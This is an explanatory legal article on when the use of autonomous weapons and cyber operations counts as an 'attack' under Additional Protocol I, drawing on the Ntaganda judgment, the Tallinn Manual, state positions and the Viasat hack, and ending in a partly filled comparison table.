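# When the Use of an Autonomous Weapon Counts as an "Attack" in the Law of War

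## What the law of war means by "attack"

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whatever their reasons for going to war. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, and most of those rules apply only to an "attack". The definition, in Article 49(1), is "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence."

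The definition of "attack" in Additional Protocol I of 1977 is rarely hard to apply to a soldier who aims a rifle and pulls the trigger, because one person decides, acts and causes the violence within about a second. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets after activation without further human intervention, so the decision to activate it and the violence can be hours apart. A commander may activate it in the morning, and it may strike three vehicles in the afternoon. Whether there has been an attack, when it began, and how many attacks there were then depend on how one reads the Protocol's one-sentence definition.

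### The elements of Article 49(1)

An attack is an *act*, something that somebody does. In the position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even where people describe the machine as "deciding". The treaty refers to "attacks" and "acts" in the plural but contains no rule for counting them.

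*Violence* has meant physical force since the ICRC first proposed the term. Its Draft Rules of 1956, to which governments hardly reacted, referred to acts of violence "by force of arms", and the accompanying commentary focused on physical harm. Ori Pomson, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, traces this history in *Ntaganda Appeals Chamber Judgment Divided on Meaning of "Attack"* and finds no record of any state objecting to the substance of the definition while the Protocol was being negotiated. He also argues that the text supports this meaning, because the rules on attacks repeatedly mention incidental death, injury and damage, which are what physical force causes. On this reading, propaganda and electronic warfare are usually not attacks, and armies do not in practice apply the rules of distinction to them. It is harder to classify cyber operations that disable a machine without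 breaking it.

*Against the adversary* cannot mean only against enemy troops. If it did, shelling a village with no soldiers in it would not be an attack, and the ban on attacking civilians would prohibit nothing. Pomson also reads the phrase as requiring that whoever uses the force intend to harm the adversary. Under that requirement, a squad that blows a hole in a wall to get through it, or clears a field of fire, is not carrying out an attack, even though it destroys things on purpose. The phrase allows that reading, but it could just as easily refer to the target of the force as to the purpose of using it.

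The phrase *in offence or in defence* makes the IHL meaning of "attack" broader than the ordinary one, because it includes repelling an assault. When a ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile, the ship has carried out an attack, because the crew acted by activating the gun, the shells are violence, and the missile belongs to the adversary. Under Article 49(2), the rules cover attacks wherever they take place, regardless of whose territory it is.

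Because the example happens at sea, not all the targeting rules may apply. Under Article 49(3), this part of the Protocol applies to naval and air warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and otherwise leaves the existing law of war at sea and in the air unchanged. Firing a gun over open ocean is therefore an attack under the definition, but it does not trigger all the treaty rules on targeting. For operations at sea, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The full rules apply close to a harbour town, where shells and debris may fall on houses.

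### What depends on the word

Three principles make up most of the law on targeting. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the practical steps that those who plan or decide on an attack take to limit civilian harm, such as checking the target and choosing a less harmful weapon.

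The Protocol spreads these principles over several articles, and they do not all have the same reach.

| Provision | What it requires | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 48 | Distinguish at all times, and direct operations only against military objectives | Military operations |
| Article 51(1) | General protection of civilians against dangers from military operations | Military operations |
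| Article 51(2), (4) and (5) | Do not make civilians the object of attack; no indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks | Attacks (51(2) also bans threats of violence meant chiefly to terrorise civilians) |
| Article 52 | Limit attacks strictly to military objectives | Attacks (52(1) also bans reprisals against civilian objects) |
| Article 53 | No acts of hostility against cultural heritage and places of worship that form part of it | Acts of hostility, a wider class than attacks |
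| Article 54(2) | Do not attack, destroy, remove or render useless food, water and the like in order to deny them to civilians or the enemy | Attacks and other acts |
| Article 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | Military operations |
| Article 57(2) | Verify the target, minimise harm, cancel or suspend where necessary, warn | Attacks |

When an act falls below the threshold, civilians lose the most exact of these protections. The specific ban on making them the object of attack does not apply. Those carrying out the act do not have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain, and Article 57(2) does not require them to verify targets, give warnings or cancel the operation. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in the online cyber law toolkit of the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, therefore treats whether an act is an attack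 as essential to many of the rules that derive from the three principles.

The duty of constant care and Article 48 still apply, but both are general, and neither includes a test for how much care is enough. Article 48 is also narrower in practice than its wording suggests. Read literally, it would forbid an army to aim propaganda at civilians, since civilians are not a military objective. Yet psychological operations are a common part of war, so states evidently take even "operations" to have some limit.

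### "Armed attack" is a different term

An "attack" under Article 49(1) is different from an "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter. As *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* explains, an armed attack is the condition for using force in self-defence, which is part of the law on when a state may go to war. Article 49(1) concerns how the parties fight once they are at war, and "attack" there identifies the operations to which particular prohibitions and restrictions apply.

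An act can be an attack under the law of war without being an "armed attack" that justifies self-defence. A single shot at a sentry in the third year of a war is an attack, whether or not it would have justified self-defence. A state lawfully defending itself against an invasion carries out attacks every day and must take the same precautions as the invader. The two terms are easier to confuse because the Protocol's main article on protecting civilians has the same number, 51, as the UN Charter's article on self-defence.

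### States outside the Protocol

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it.

These states are still bound by customary law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as binding. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities are found mainly in the Protocol and, in parallel, in custom, for both wars between states and civil wars. But Yves Sandoz, co-editor of the ICRC's commentary on the 1977 Protocols, cautioned that one cannot simply say that the Protocols are, or are not, part of customary law. Each rule has to be checked separately. There is a good case that the definition of attack is custom, since Pomson finds much the same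 understanding in state practice before and after 1977. The same is true of the definition of a military objective, which the International Criminal Court (2019) applied as custom when it tried the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda for crimes in a civil war. For the more detailed duties, a US or Israeli legal adviser has to ask whether the customary rule has the same content as the treaty rule.

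### The Ntaganda case

The Ntaganda trial also showed that the meaning of "attack" was still unsettled. Ntaganda was deputy chief of staff of an armed group that fought in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2002 and 2003. He was charged with, among other crimes, the war crime of attacking protected objects, which include hospitals and buildings dedicated to religion. The trial judges adopted the definition in Article 49(1) and held that this crime is one committed during the actual conduct of hostilities.

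The judges found that Ntaganda's soldiers had carried out an attack when they fired projectiles at a health centre while advancing into the village of Sayo. Looting the hospital in Mongbwalu was not an attack, because pillage is not an act of violence against the adversary. In Sayo the soldiers had also set up a base in the church, broken its doors, dug trenches around it and lit a cooking fire inside, but this came some time after the assault, so it was not an attack either. At a hospital in Bambu they had shot nine patients dead, but the judges found that the violence was directed at the patients and that the evidence did not show the building itself to be the object of the attack. The International Criminal Court added that the prosecution need not prove any damage, only that the perpetrator launched the attack.

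The prosecutor appealed over the hospital in Mongbwalu and the church. In March 2021 the appeal judges of the International Criminal Court (2021) rejected the appeal by four to one, but the four judges in the majority disagreed about the reasons.

In their separate opinion (2021), Howard Morrison and Piotr Hofmański agreed with the trial judges. They read "attack" as "combat action", a definition they took from the ICRC's 1987 commentary, and pointed out that the Protocol uses a broader phrase, "acts of hostility", elsewhere. They also traced the crime back through an American proposal of 1997 to a 1907 rule on sieges and bombardments. They rejected the prosecutor's argument that it also derives from a neighbouring rule on seizure and destruction in occupied territory. In their view, any remaining ambiguity had to favour the accused.

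Solomy Balungi Bossa agreed that an attack requires hostilities, but thought hostilities were still under way in Mongbwalu when the soldiers swept the town. She upheld the acquittal on these incidents partly because other charges would have fitted better. Chile Eboe-Osuji held that an attack can take place outside active hostilities and needs no particular motive, but he too thought the prosecutor had picked the wrong charge. Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, dissenting, would have counted the preparation, the combat action and its immediate aftermath as part of an attack. Three of the five judges therefore thought the trial judges were wrong about timing, but no single meaning of "attack" had a majority.

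Pomson attributes the disagreement to method. Eboe-Osuji and Ibáñez Carranza started from dictionaries, although the court's statute places these crimes within the established framework of international law, where "attack" already had a meaning. Eboe-Osuji worried about how to explain to an ordinary soldier that the same conduct counts as an attack for crimes against humanity but not for war crimes. Pomson answers that soldiers learn their rules of engagement, and that the wide reading would make wall-breaching and fortification crimes. Heyns, Casey-Maslen and Probert, in *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict*, object that Article 49 does not fully settle the word's meaning, because the law protecting particular persons and objects uses it too. They have a point about hospitals, which the Geneva Conventions protected from attack in 1949, long before anyone had agreed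 on a definition, but Pomson's approach is stronger for the Protocol's own targeting rules.

The judges were interpreting a crime in a case about a civil war, so their opinions do not fix the meaning of Article 49(1) for every purpose. Still, the five judges could not agree on when an attack ends, even though no weapon in Ituri chose its own targets. Ibáñez Carranza's view also affects when an attack starts. If preparation is part of the attack, then the attack starts before any shooting, and with an autonomous weapon, people make most of their decisions during preparation.

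### Autonomous weapons and the moments in their use

The ICRC and many states define an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention after a person has activated the weapon. It applies force when sensor data match a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The definition includes mines but not a missile that steers itself to a target a person has already chosen.

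Ships' close-in guns and some loitering munitions are examples of autonomous weapons already in service. A close-in gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it tracks approaching objects and fires at any that fit the profile of an incoming missile. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on a target. It is an autonomous weapon only if it can find and strike a target by its profile, such as a radar signal, without an operator choosing the target.

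Using these weapons involves the same steps, though not always in the same order. People first *set the parameters*, which are the target profile, the search area and how long the weapon may search. *Activation* is the point after which the system needs no further human act to select and engage a target. *Launch* is the physical release of a weapon, and it can come before or after activation. The gun's crew activate it, and it fires shells only when it engages something. A loitering munition may take off first, with the operator activating it only once it is over the search area. But if the crew have programmed it to begin searching at a certain point on its route without further instruction, activation came no later than launch, even if the sensor comes on half an hour into the flight, because the system needs no human act after launch.

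*Selection* follows when the system picks out an object that matches the profile, and *engagement* occurs when it applies force to that object. With the gun, the two may be seconds apart and may happen many times during one activation. A munition that blows itself up on its target engages once. Until it does, its user probably does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

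*Deactivation* ends the period in which the weapon can engage. The gun's crew switch it off, and a munition that has found no target may destroy or disarm itself if it was built to. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all present systems in real time and can intervene, so an operator who is quick enough can also deactivate the weapon between selection and engagement.

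## Deciding whether an operation is an attack at all

An autonomous system can photograph a road, jam a radio, send coordinates to an artillery battery or shut down a computer without engaging anything. The rules on attacks apply to these acts only if they count as violence. Lawyers have debated this question most thoroughly for cyber operations, whose means release no physical force.

### From violent means to violent consequences

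Much of that argument starts from CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, a set of rules with commentary on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, edited both editions, and nineteen experts wrote the second. The Manual represents only their views and binds no state, not even those that sponsor the centre.

The 2013 and 2017 editions of the Tallinn Manual define a cyber attack in the same words. A cyber operation counts, in offence or in defence, if one can reasonably expect it to cause "injury or death to persons or damage or destruction to objects". Schmitt renumbered the rules in the second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, so Rule 30 became Rule 92. In 2021 the CCDCOE invited outside experts to contribute to a third edition, partly because states had begun to publish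 more detailed positions. That project is ongoing, according to Just Security's profile of Marko Milanovic, one of its general editors, and has not yet changed the rule.

In *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law*, Schmitt concluded that an act such as typing a command can be violent because of its consequences. His reasons were that lawyers already regarded the use of poison gas and germs as an attack long before 1977, although neither releases kinetic force, and that the Protocol's rules on attacks are concerned with death, injury and damage. An operator who opens a dam's gates by computer and floods the valley has therefore carried out an attack, just as a bomber crew would have, even if the dam's control system still works.

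This step is no longer controversial. Sweden, for example, holds that an operation's effects, not its means, determine whether it is an attack. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that nobody seems to defend the opposite view publicly, though some governments that have stayed silent may hold it.

In deciding whether an operation is an attack, the Tallinn experts excluded trivial damage but counted serious illness, as well as severe mental suffering if it amounts to injury. They also counted reasonably foreseeable harm well away from the target.

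### When a thing stops working but does not break

The experts agreed on the definition but not on what "damage" means. Suppose an operation stops a power grid's control system from working without obvious physical destruction. A majority held that this is damage if restoring the system requires replacing physical components. Schmitt (2019) recounts in *Wired warfare 3.0* that they split beyond that point. Some counted only cases where physical parts must be replaced, while others also counted cases where the owner must reinstall the operating system or particular data the system needs to function. The widest view was that any object that no longer works is damaged, regardless of the cause or the remedy.

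Most of the experts did not think the law yet counted blocking email across a whole country as an attack if the equipment stayed intact. All agreed that inconvenience alone does not make an operation an attack.

Some also argue that destroying data can be an attack even if every machine keeps running, because data is an object. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected this, reasoning that nobody can see or touch data. The minority replied that an enemy could then delete a country's tax records and bank accounts without damaging a "civilian object".

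The case for a narrow reading of "attack" rests largely on military practice, since armies have not applied the rules on attacks to jamming, propaganda or the seizure of property. Israel argues from this history that physical damage has always been part of the term's legal meaning, and that no special rule for computers has replaced it. The wording of the rules also gives the narrow reading some support, because an outage that causes no death, injury or damage leaves nothing to weigh in a proportionality assessment. But that argument assumes that disabling an object does not count as damaging it, which is the point in dispute.

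Schmitt has never taken the narrowest view of what counts as an attack. In 2012 he counted an object as destroyed if an operation "breaks" it, so that it needs repair to work, and he regarded anything wider as a proposal for new law. In 2014 he suggested that states might begin to treat cyber operations that disrupt essential civilian functions as attacks. He later withdrew this because it confused the meaning of "attack" with a special protection for certain services. By 2019 he was calling the uncertainty "untenable" from a humanitarian perspective, and he asked states to promise, as a matter of policy, not to disrupt those functions by cyber means.

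The ICRC takes the wide view. In 2011 it noted that Article 52(2), which defines military objectives, mentions "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture, and inferred that it does not matter how an object is disabled. Schmitt correctly replied that Article 52(2) determines what one may attack, a question that comes up only once there is an attack. The ICRC made a stronger argument in 2015, that the rules exist to protect civilians from the effects of hostilities and an overly restrictive definition of attack would defeat that purpose. Ireland makes the same point about electricity, banking and communications networks, which an enemy could make useless under such a definition without breaking any rule on attacks.

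The argument from purpose does not settle which disruptions count as attacks, though. The ICRC itself accepts that jamming radio or television has not traditionally been an attack, even though a jammed radio does not work either. Under France's test, which is the most usable, a temporary or reversible outage counts if the adversary must act to restore the system, such as by repairing equipment, replacing a part or reinstalling a network. Jamming a radio would not meet this test, because the radio works again when the jamming stops, but erasing a computer would, because somebody has to fix it.

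### Where states stand

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, July 2026) sorts governments' published positions. Biggio and Kastelic wrote the study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Of the 24 states that mention the concept of attack, they class six as restrictive, meaning that only physical harm counts, and twelve as expansive, meaning that physical damage is not required. The other six either do not elaborate or want further study.

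The six restrictive states are Australia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but they are not equally restrictive. Israel expressly rejects mere loss of functionality as sufficient, and Denmark requires injury, death or physical damage. The United Kingdom requires only that the effects be the same as, or similar to, those of kinetic action that would be an attack. That test could cover hackers disabling a telephone exchange as completely as a bomb would. New Zealand counts "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which can be read narrowly or widely. Biggio and Kastelic take it to mean permanent and irreversible loss, while the CCDCOE toolkit lists New Zealand among the states with a wide reading.

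Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan and Slovenia are among the twelve states that define an attack broadly. Costa Rica goes furthest on loss of functionality. It treats any disabling of a computer, temporary or permanent, as damage, and so counts encrypting data with ransomware as an attack. Germany counts harmful effects on stored information, but not breaking into a network and copying data. Japan says only that operations which neutralise military targets may be attacks, depending on the circumstances. Pakistan includes disinformation that spreads fear and chaos among civilians, which hardly any other government would call an attack under the law of war.

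A split of twelve to six is not enough to establish a customary rule, though it may look like a trend. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counted 37 states with a published position on any part of international law in cyberspace, under a fifth of the UN's members. The United States has listed factors to consider, including whether the effects are kinetic and how far they reach, without setting a threshold.

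### The Viasat outage under each reading

Hours before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled modems on the American company Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. Ukraine's armed forces used some of the terminals for command and control. Inna Zavorotko, a colonel who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, describes the case in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). The hackers used AcidRain, a program that remotely erases modems and routers, and more than 20 governments attributed it to Russia.

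The operation affected thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands across the rest of Europe. Nearly 9,000 subscribers of one French provider lost internet access, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. The network disruption lasted more than two weeks. Ukrainian officials said the operation had no tactical effect because the army had prepared other links. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, so IHL already applied.

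| What counts as damage | Was the Viasat operation an attack? |
| --- | --- |
| Physical harm only | No, unless the hackers should have expected physical harm further on, such as an accident at a wind farm |
| Also an outage that requires new physical parts | Only if nobody could revive an erased modem by reloading its software |
| Also an outage that requires reinstalled software or essential data | Yes |
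| Any loss of functionality | Yes |
| Also the destruction of data alone | Yes, and it would be even if the modems had kept working |

Under the second row, a modem did not need new parts if a technician could have reloaded its software, even if the company found it quicker to post the customer a new one. Israel's position includes the point that physical damage is a technical fact, which does not depend on how the other side chooses to deal with the loss. The row also means, awkwardly, that two operations with identical effects on a town can differ in law because one make of modem has a working reset function and the other does not, and the hackers have to judge this in advance.

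Zavorotko concludes that the operation broke the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but the ban applies only if the operation was an attack. Under the Green Paper, an internal guide her ministry is developing, an attack requires injury, physical damage, or a loss of functionality that can be fixed only by replacing physical components. By that standard, her conclusion needs evidence that the modems could not be repaired through software.

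The Tallinn experts also treated a cyber operation as part of an attack when it belongs to a larger violent operation, as when hackers switch off a site's defences just before aircraft bomb it. Zavorotko calls the Viasat hack a supporting fire for the ground offensive. That comparison works well if a particular assault depended on the outage, but less well if the outage was meant to hinder a whole army on the first day of an invasion.

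She also thinks the Green Paper's test could cover the December 2023 hack of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The hack cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled relays for air-raid alerts. The loss of the alerts is the best argument for calling the hack an attack, because people who get no warning may foreseeably be killed. That is enough under any reading of the term.

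If the operation was an attack, the hackers had to weigh the expected civilian losses against the military gain. Otherwise, they owed civilians, including customers in France and Germany, only general duties such as taking constant care to spare them.

### What autonomous systems do short of firing

The Tallinn experts wrote their test for cyber operations, so applying it to drones and jammers is an inference. The inference is a small step because the test comes from Article 49(1), which covers every means of warfare. Autonomy makes no difference at this stage, since a harmless act does not become violent when a machine controls its timing.

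*Reconnaissance* is the easiest case. A drone that maps a trench line by itself is not expected to hurt anyone or break anything. France and Germany exclude intelligence gathering and the copying of data from their broad definitions of attack, and Costa Rica excludes stealing data from a network. An aircraft that can also fire may therefore fly for hours without anyone carrying out an attack, if its crew keep it in an observation-only mode.

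Jamming is usually not an attack, but it can be, depending on what relies on the signal. Israel gives the example of an operation that cuts the electricity at a military airfield and is expected to make an aircraft crash. By the same reasoning, using a jammer that picks its own frequencies is not an attack if it only silences a headquarters for an hour, but it is an attack if its users should expect it to bring down drones that cannot fly without a signal.

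*Passing on target data* can be part of an attack even though it destroys nothing by itself. A soldier who points a laser at a bridge to guide a bomb is taking part in the attack on the bridge, a comparison the Tallinn experts used for cyber operations. The same reasoning applies to a drone that sends an artillery battery the live position of a vehicle, but not to one that adds the vehicle to a map for next week's planners. If the data goes straight to a loitering munition that strikes without a further human decision, it makes more sense to treat the drone and the munition as one autonomous weapon.

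*Software that chooses and disables computers* is the hard case. Suppose a cyber unit releases a program into an enemy network to find military machines and erase them, without anyone approving each target. If the victims will only have to reinstall their software, an Israeli legal adviser would say this is not an attack, while a French one would say it is. The unit does not know exactly which machines the program will choose, so it has to consider the harm it can reasonably expect across all the machines the program could reach. If one of them may control the valves in a chemical plant, the operation could be an attack under every interpretation.

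The limits people set before release, such as which addresses and types of machine the program may touch, can therefore determine whether there is an attack as well as whether it is lawful. Biggio and Kastelic discuss a similar case, in which a data-erasing program spreads uncontrollably between civilian and military files in two data centres. Because no physical damage is expected, this is not an attack under the narrow reading, but under the wide reading it is an unlawful indiscriminate attack. An adviser whose government has taken no position would be wise to treat any operation that causes an outage the enemy must repair as an attack. This mostly means some extra checking of targets, which allies with a wider reading may require anyway.

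### Common mistakes

How violent an operation's means look is a poor guide to whether it is an attack. For example, a few lines of code may open a dam, even though they look less warlike than a truck-sized jammer.

An operation can be an attack even if it harms no one. In April 2022 hackers deployed a program called Industroyer2 against a Ukrainian electricity provider, intending to cut off about two million people. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET caught it at the last minute. If the expected outage would have made the operation an attack, it was one even though the power stayed on, just as firing a missile is an attack even if the enemy shoots it down. The Tallinn experts took the same view of malware planted to activate later, although some of them thought the attack began only when it activated. Sabotage can also be an attack when the victim mistakes it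 for a mechanical fault.

Deciding whether an operation is an attack also requires considering harm beyond the targeted device. Cutting power to a district may leave the grid undamaged but kill patients in intensive care, and states including Denmark, Norway and the United States count such indirect harm when it is foreseeable.

An operation that is not an attack can still be unlawful. Separate rules protect medical units, and the United States holds that a cyber operation that destroys or seizes enemy property must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war even if it is not an attack. The label used in a military plan does not determine whether an operation is legally an attack. In 2012 the US Defense Department's dictionary defined "computer network attack" to include merely disrupting information on a computer, so a staff officer could correctly use the term for an operation that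 was not an attack under Article 49(1).

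## Deciding when an autonomous attack begins and how many attacks there are

Suppose a commander activates an armed drone at eight in the morning to search a road for enemy armoured vehicles until dusk. It strikes three of them, at two, three and five o'clock. The commander has clearly attacked the enemy, but lawyers disagree about whether this was one attack or three, and whether it began at eight or in the afternoon.

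The number of attacks matters because commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military gain for each attack. The starting time matters because precautions depend on what is feasible in the circumstances "at the time". In a report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac (2021) point out that governments relying on this phrase have not explained whether it means when the weapon is activated or when it reaches the target area.

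### Mines and delayed malware

Mines raised the same problem long before drones did, because the soldier who lays a mine may be far away when it explodes. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 49 (reproduced in the Case Matrix Network's online guide to the evidence for war crimes) reports an earlier enquiry into whether placing mines is an attack. The "general feeling" was that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person.

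That authority is thin and can be read in two ways. A mine may endanger people from the moment a soldier lays it, or only once somebody comes near. Boulanin and colleagues find the same ambiguity with autonomous weapons. Direct danger could begin when the weapon selects a person or object to strike, when it identifies a potential target, or when it is activated, since everyone in the search area is then potentially at risk. The test also makes the start of an attack depend on where people are. A mine in an empty valley might not count as an attack for months, although the same mine would count as one at once on a busy footpath.

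A later treaty avoids this difficulty for mines used on land. The amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. Article 3(8) repeats much of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it bans indiscriminate "use", defined as any "placement" of a mine that, for example, may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Article 3(11) requires effective advance warning of any emplacement that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Soldiers must therefore consider the danger to civilians when they lay the mine, even if nobody comes near it for a year.

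The ICRC relies on these provisions to argue that an autonomous attack begins at activation, and Boulanin and colleagues agree that activation is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine. But the change of wording could also support the opposite conclusion, because the drafters could have kept the word "attack" if everyone had agreed that laying a mine was one. The 1996 rules are better evidence of when people must make the legal judgement than of what "attack" means.

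Most of the Tallinn experts counted delayed malware as an attack once it was planted, but some counted it only once it activated. This difference can determine whether there was an attack at all. Suppose hackers plant a program that will wreck a pumping station in a week, then remove it after three days. Most of the experts would say the hackers carried out an attack, and the others would say they only prepared one.

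An autonomous weapon is more like malware that waits for a particular event than malware set on a timer. Hackers who set a timer know which machine they will damage and when, while the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither the exact target nor the time.

### One attack for the whole mission

The simplest view is that activating the weapon begins a single attack that includes every engagement until the weapon stops. The ICRC raises this possibility without naming any government or scholar who holds it. The view fits the treaty's definition of an attack as an "act", since the commander acted only once. It also fits how people talk about older weapons, since they count a burst of machine-gun fire as one attack rather than counting each bullet separately.

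A burst lasts a few seconds, though, while the drone is active all day. Suppose its first two strikes destroy tanks on an empty road, and the third destroys a single armoured car beside a crowded bus stop and kills fifteen civilians. Taken alone, the third strike may well be disproportionate. If the whole day is one attack, the fifteen deaths are weighed against two tanks and an armoured car, and they seem less excessive. A commander could therefore make a doubtful strike easier to justify just by leaving the weapon on longer.

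Supporters of the single-attack view could reply that governments already assess attacks in groups. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, and the US military's law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC answers that even an attack as a whole must be an event with defined limits. In its view, whether several strikes can be considered together depends on how they are related, for example whether all are meant to destroy one composite military objective. By that test, strikes on three vehicles that happened to use the same road on the same day could not be considered together.

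Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I also limits this kind of grouping by prohibiting bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether this stops a user from programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission, or allows it when the targets belong to a larger, coherent objective. States have not settled the question. Either way, the fact that unrelated strikes came from one activation is a poor reason to add up their military gains, although the attack could still begin at activation.

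### A new attack each time a target triggers the weapon

Another view is that each engagement is its own attack and begins when a target sets it off. The drone's commander would then have carried out three attacks, at two, three and five o'clock. The ICRC raises this possibility too, again without attributing it to anyone. The closest precedent is the minority view among the Tallinn experts.

This view works well for defensive weapons. A ship's crew may leave a close-in gun in automatic mode for a week without any missile coming near. It would be odd to say that they had been carrying out an attack all week, especially if the gun never fired.

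One objection is that no human decides anything at two o'clock. The drone strikes a vehicle that matches the target profile while the commander is busy with something else. If the attack begins only at two, the commander might claim that the rules on attacks did not yet apply at eight, when there was still a decision to make.

That claim would fail because Article 57(2) also binds people who *plan* an attack. A staff officer who spends Monday planning an air raid must take precautions that day, although the attack begins on Friday. Likewise, the drone's commander must take precautions before activation, even if the attack begins in the afternoon.

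The trigger view is harder to defend when the weapon never fires. Suppose the commander activates the drone over a column of refugees, expecting it to mistake their tractors for armoured vehicles, but a faulty sensor prevents any strike. Under the trigger view, there has been no attack. Yet a bomber crew that drops a bomb on the same column has carried out an attack even if the bomb fails to explode. In the Ntaganda case, the International Criminal Court likewise required only that the perpetrator launch an attack, and did not require proof of damage. It is hard to see why the drone's commander should be treated more leniently because a sensor failed rather than a fuse.

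### Separate attacks that all begin at activation

The ICRC combines parts of both views. In its position paper, updated in March 2026, it argues that each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object counts as an attack, and that each of these attacks begins at activation. Simultaneous strikes on the same target count as one attack. On this view, the drone's commander has carried out three attacks, all of which began at eight o'clock.

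Besides citing the rules on mines, the ICRC argues that an attack begins at activation because humans must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. This is true of the assessments that cannot wait for a strike, but it does not prove the conclusion, since an officer planning a raid also makes assessments before the attack starts. The wording of Article 49(1) is a better argument, because it defines an attack as an act, and activation is the last human act that the weapon needs.

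One difficulty is that nobody knows at eight o'clock how many attacks have begun, because the drone may strike eight vehicles or none. The ICRC can reply that the commander does not need the exact number, because its paper requires users to ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever it happens while the weapon is active. The commander can also cap the number by limiting the drone's munitions or programming it to stop after a set number of strikes.

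Counting attacks by target also gives some strange results. The ICRC classes certain sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. If a gun crew fires one shell that releases two of these, and each targets a different vehicle, the crew has carried out two attacks. This matters little, since the crew should consider the danger around both vehicles anyway.

A weapon that finds no target is a bigger problem. If an attack means selecting and engaging something, a drone that engages nothing has not attacked. Nobody could know until the drone stopped searching at dusk whether an attack had begun at eight. But the ICRC does not apply its own formula this strictly. Later in the same paper, it describes a user who activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. It calls the activation itself an indiscriminate attack, without requiring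 that the weapon hit anything.

The example gives a better rule than the formula, because under it commanders are judged by what they could foresee when they acted. One way to reconcile the two is to say that activation always begins an attack, even if the weapon finds no target, and that each engagement must also comply with the rules on its own.

Boulanin and colleagues suggest a possible exception for weapons activated outside their operational area that start searching for targets only when they reach it, for example after a two-hour flight. But a cruise missile may also fly for a long time before it endangers anyone near its target, and the attack still begins when the crew launches it. The exception makes more sense if the weapon needs another human command on arrival, but then that command is the activation.

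### One attack within limits of time and space

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed a different approach at a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2015. It accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but argued that an attack "must be bounded in time and space".

The group worried that autonomy would gradually stretch the idea of an attack. Humans have to apply the targeting rules to each attack, so a larger "attack" means a commander makes fewer judgements, each with less information. Article 36 argued that users have less control over a weapon's effects if it operates for longer or over a wider area, if its target indicators are broader, or if more people and objects nearby match them.

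This approach handles rapid defensive fire better than the ICRC's formula. If a close-in gun shoots down six missiles in forty seconds, most sailors would call that one engagement. Article 36 could count it as one attack, while the ICRC would count six.

Under Article 36's practical test, an attack must be small enough for a commander to obtain and assess the information needed to judge whether the use of force is lawful and acceptable. The weakness is that Article 36 gave no figures. It did not say whether an attack may last ten minutes or a day, whether it may cover a road junction or a province, or when it begins. Commanders therefore largely decide for themselves how much they need to know. Still, a single figure for every situation would probably be a mistake, since an hour over open sea is very different from an hour over a market town.

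States have already agreed on numerical limits for some weapons. The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions and each submunition is designed to engage a single target object. These limits govern how weapons are built and do not define an attack, but they suggest that states could agree on maximum durations or numbers of strikes for particular kinds of autonomous weapon.

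For the drone that is active from eight until dusk, the four views give these results:

| View | When does the attack begin? | How many attacks if it strikes three vehicles? | How many if it finds no target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attack for the whole mission | At eight | One | One |
| A new attack at each trigger | At two, three and five | Three | None |
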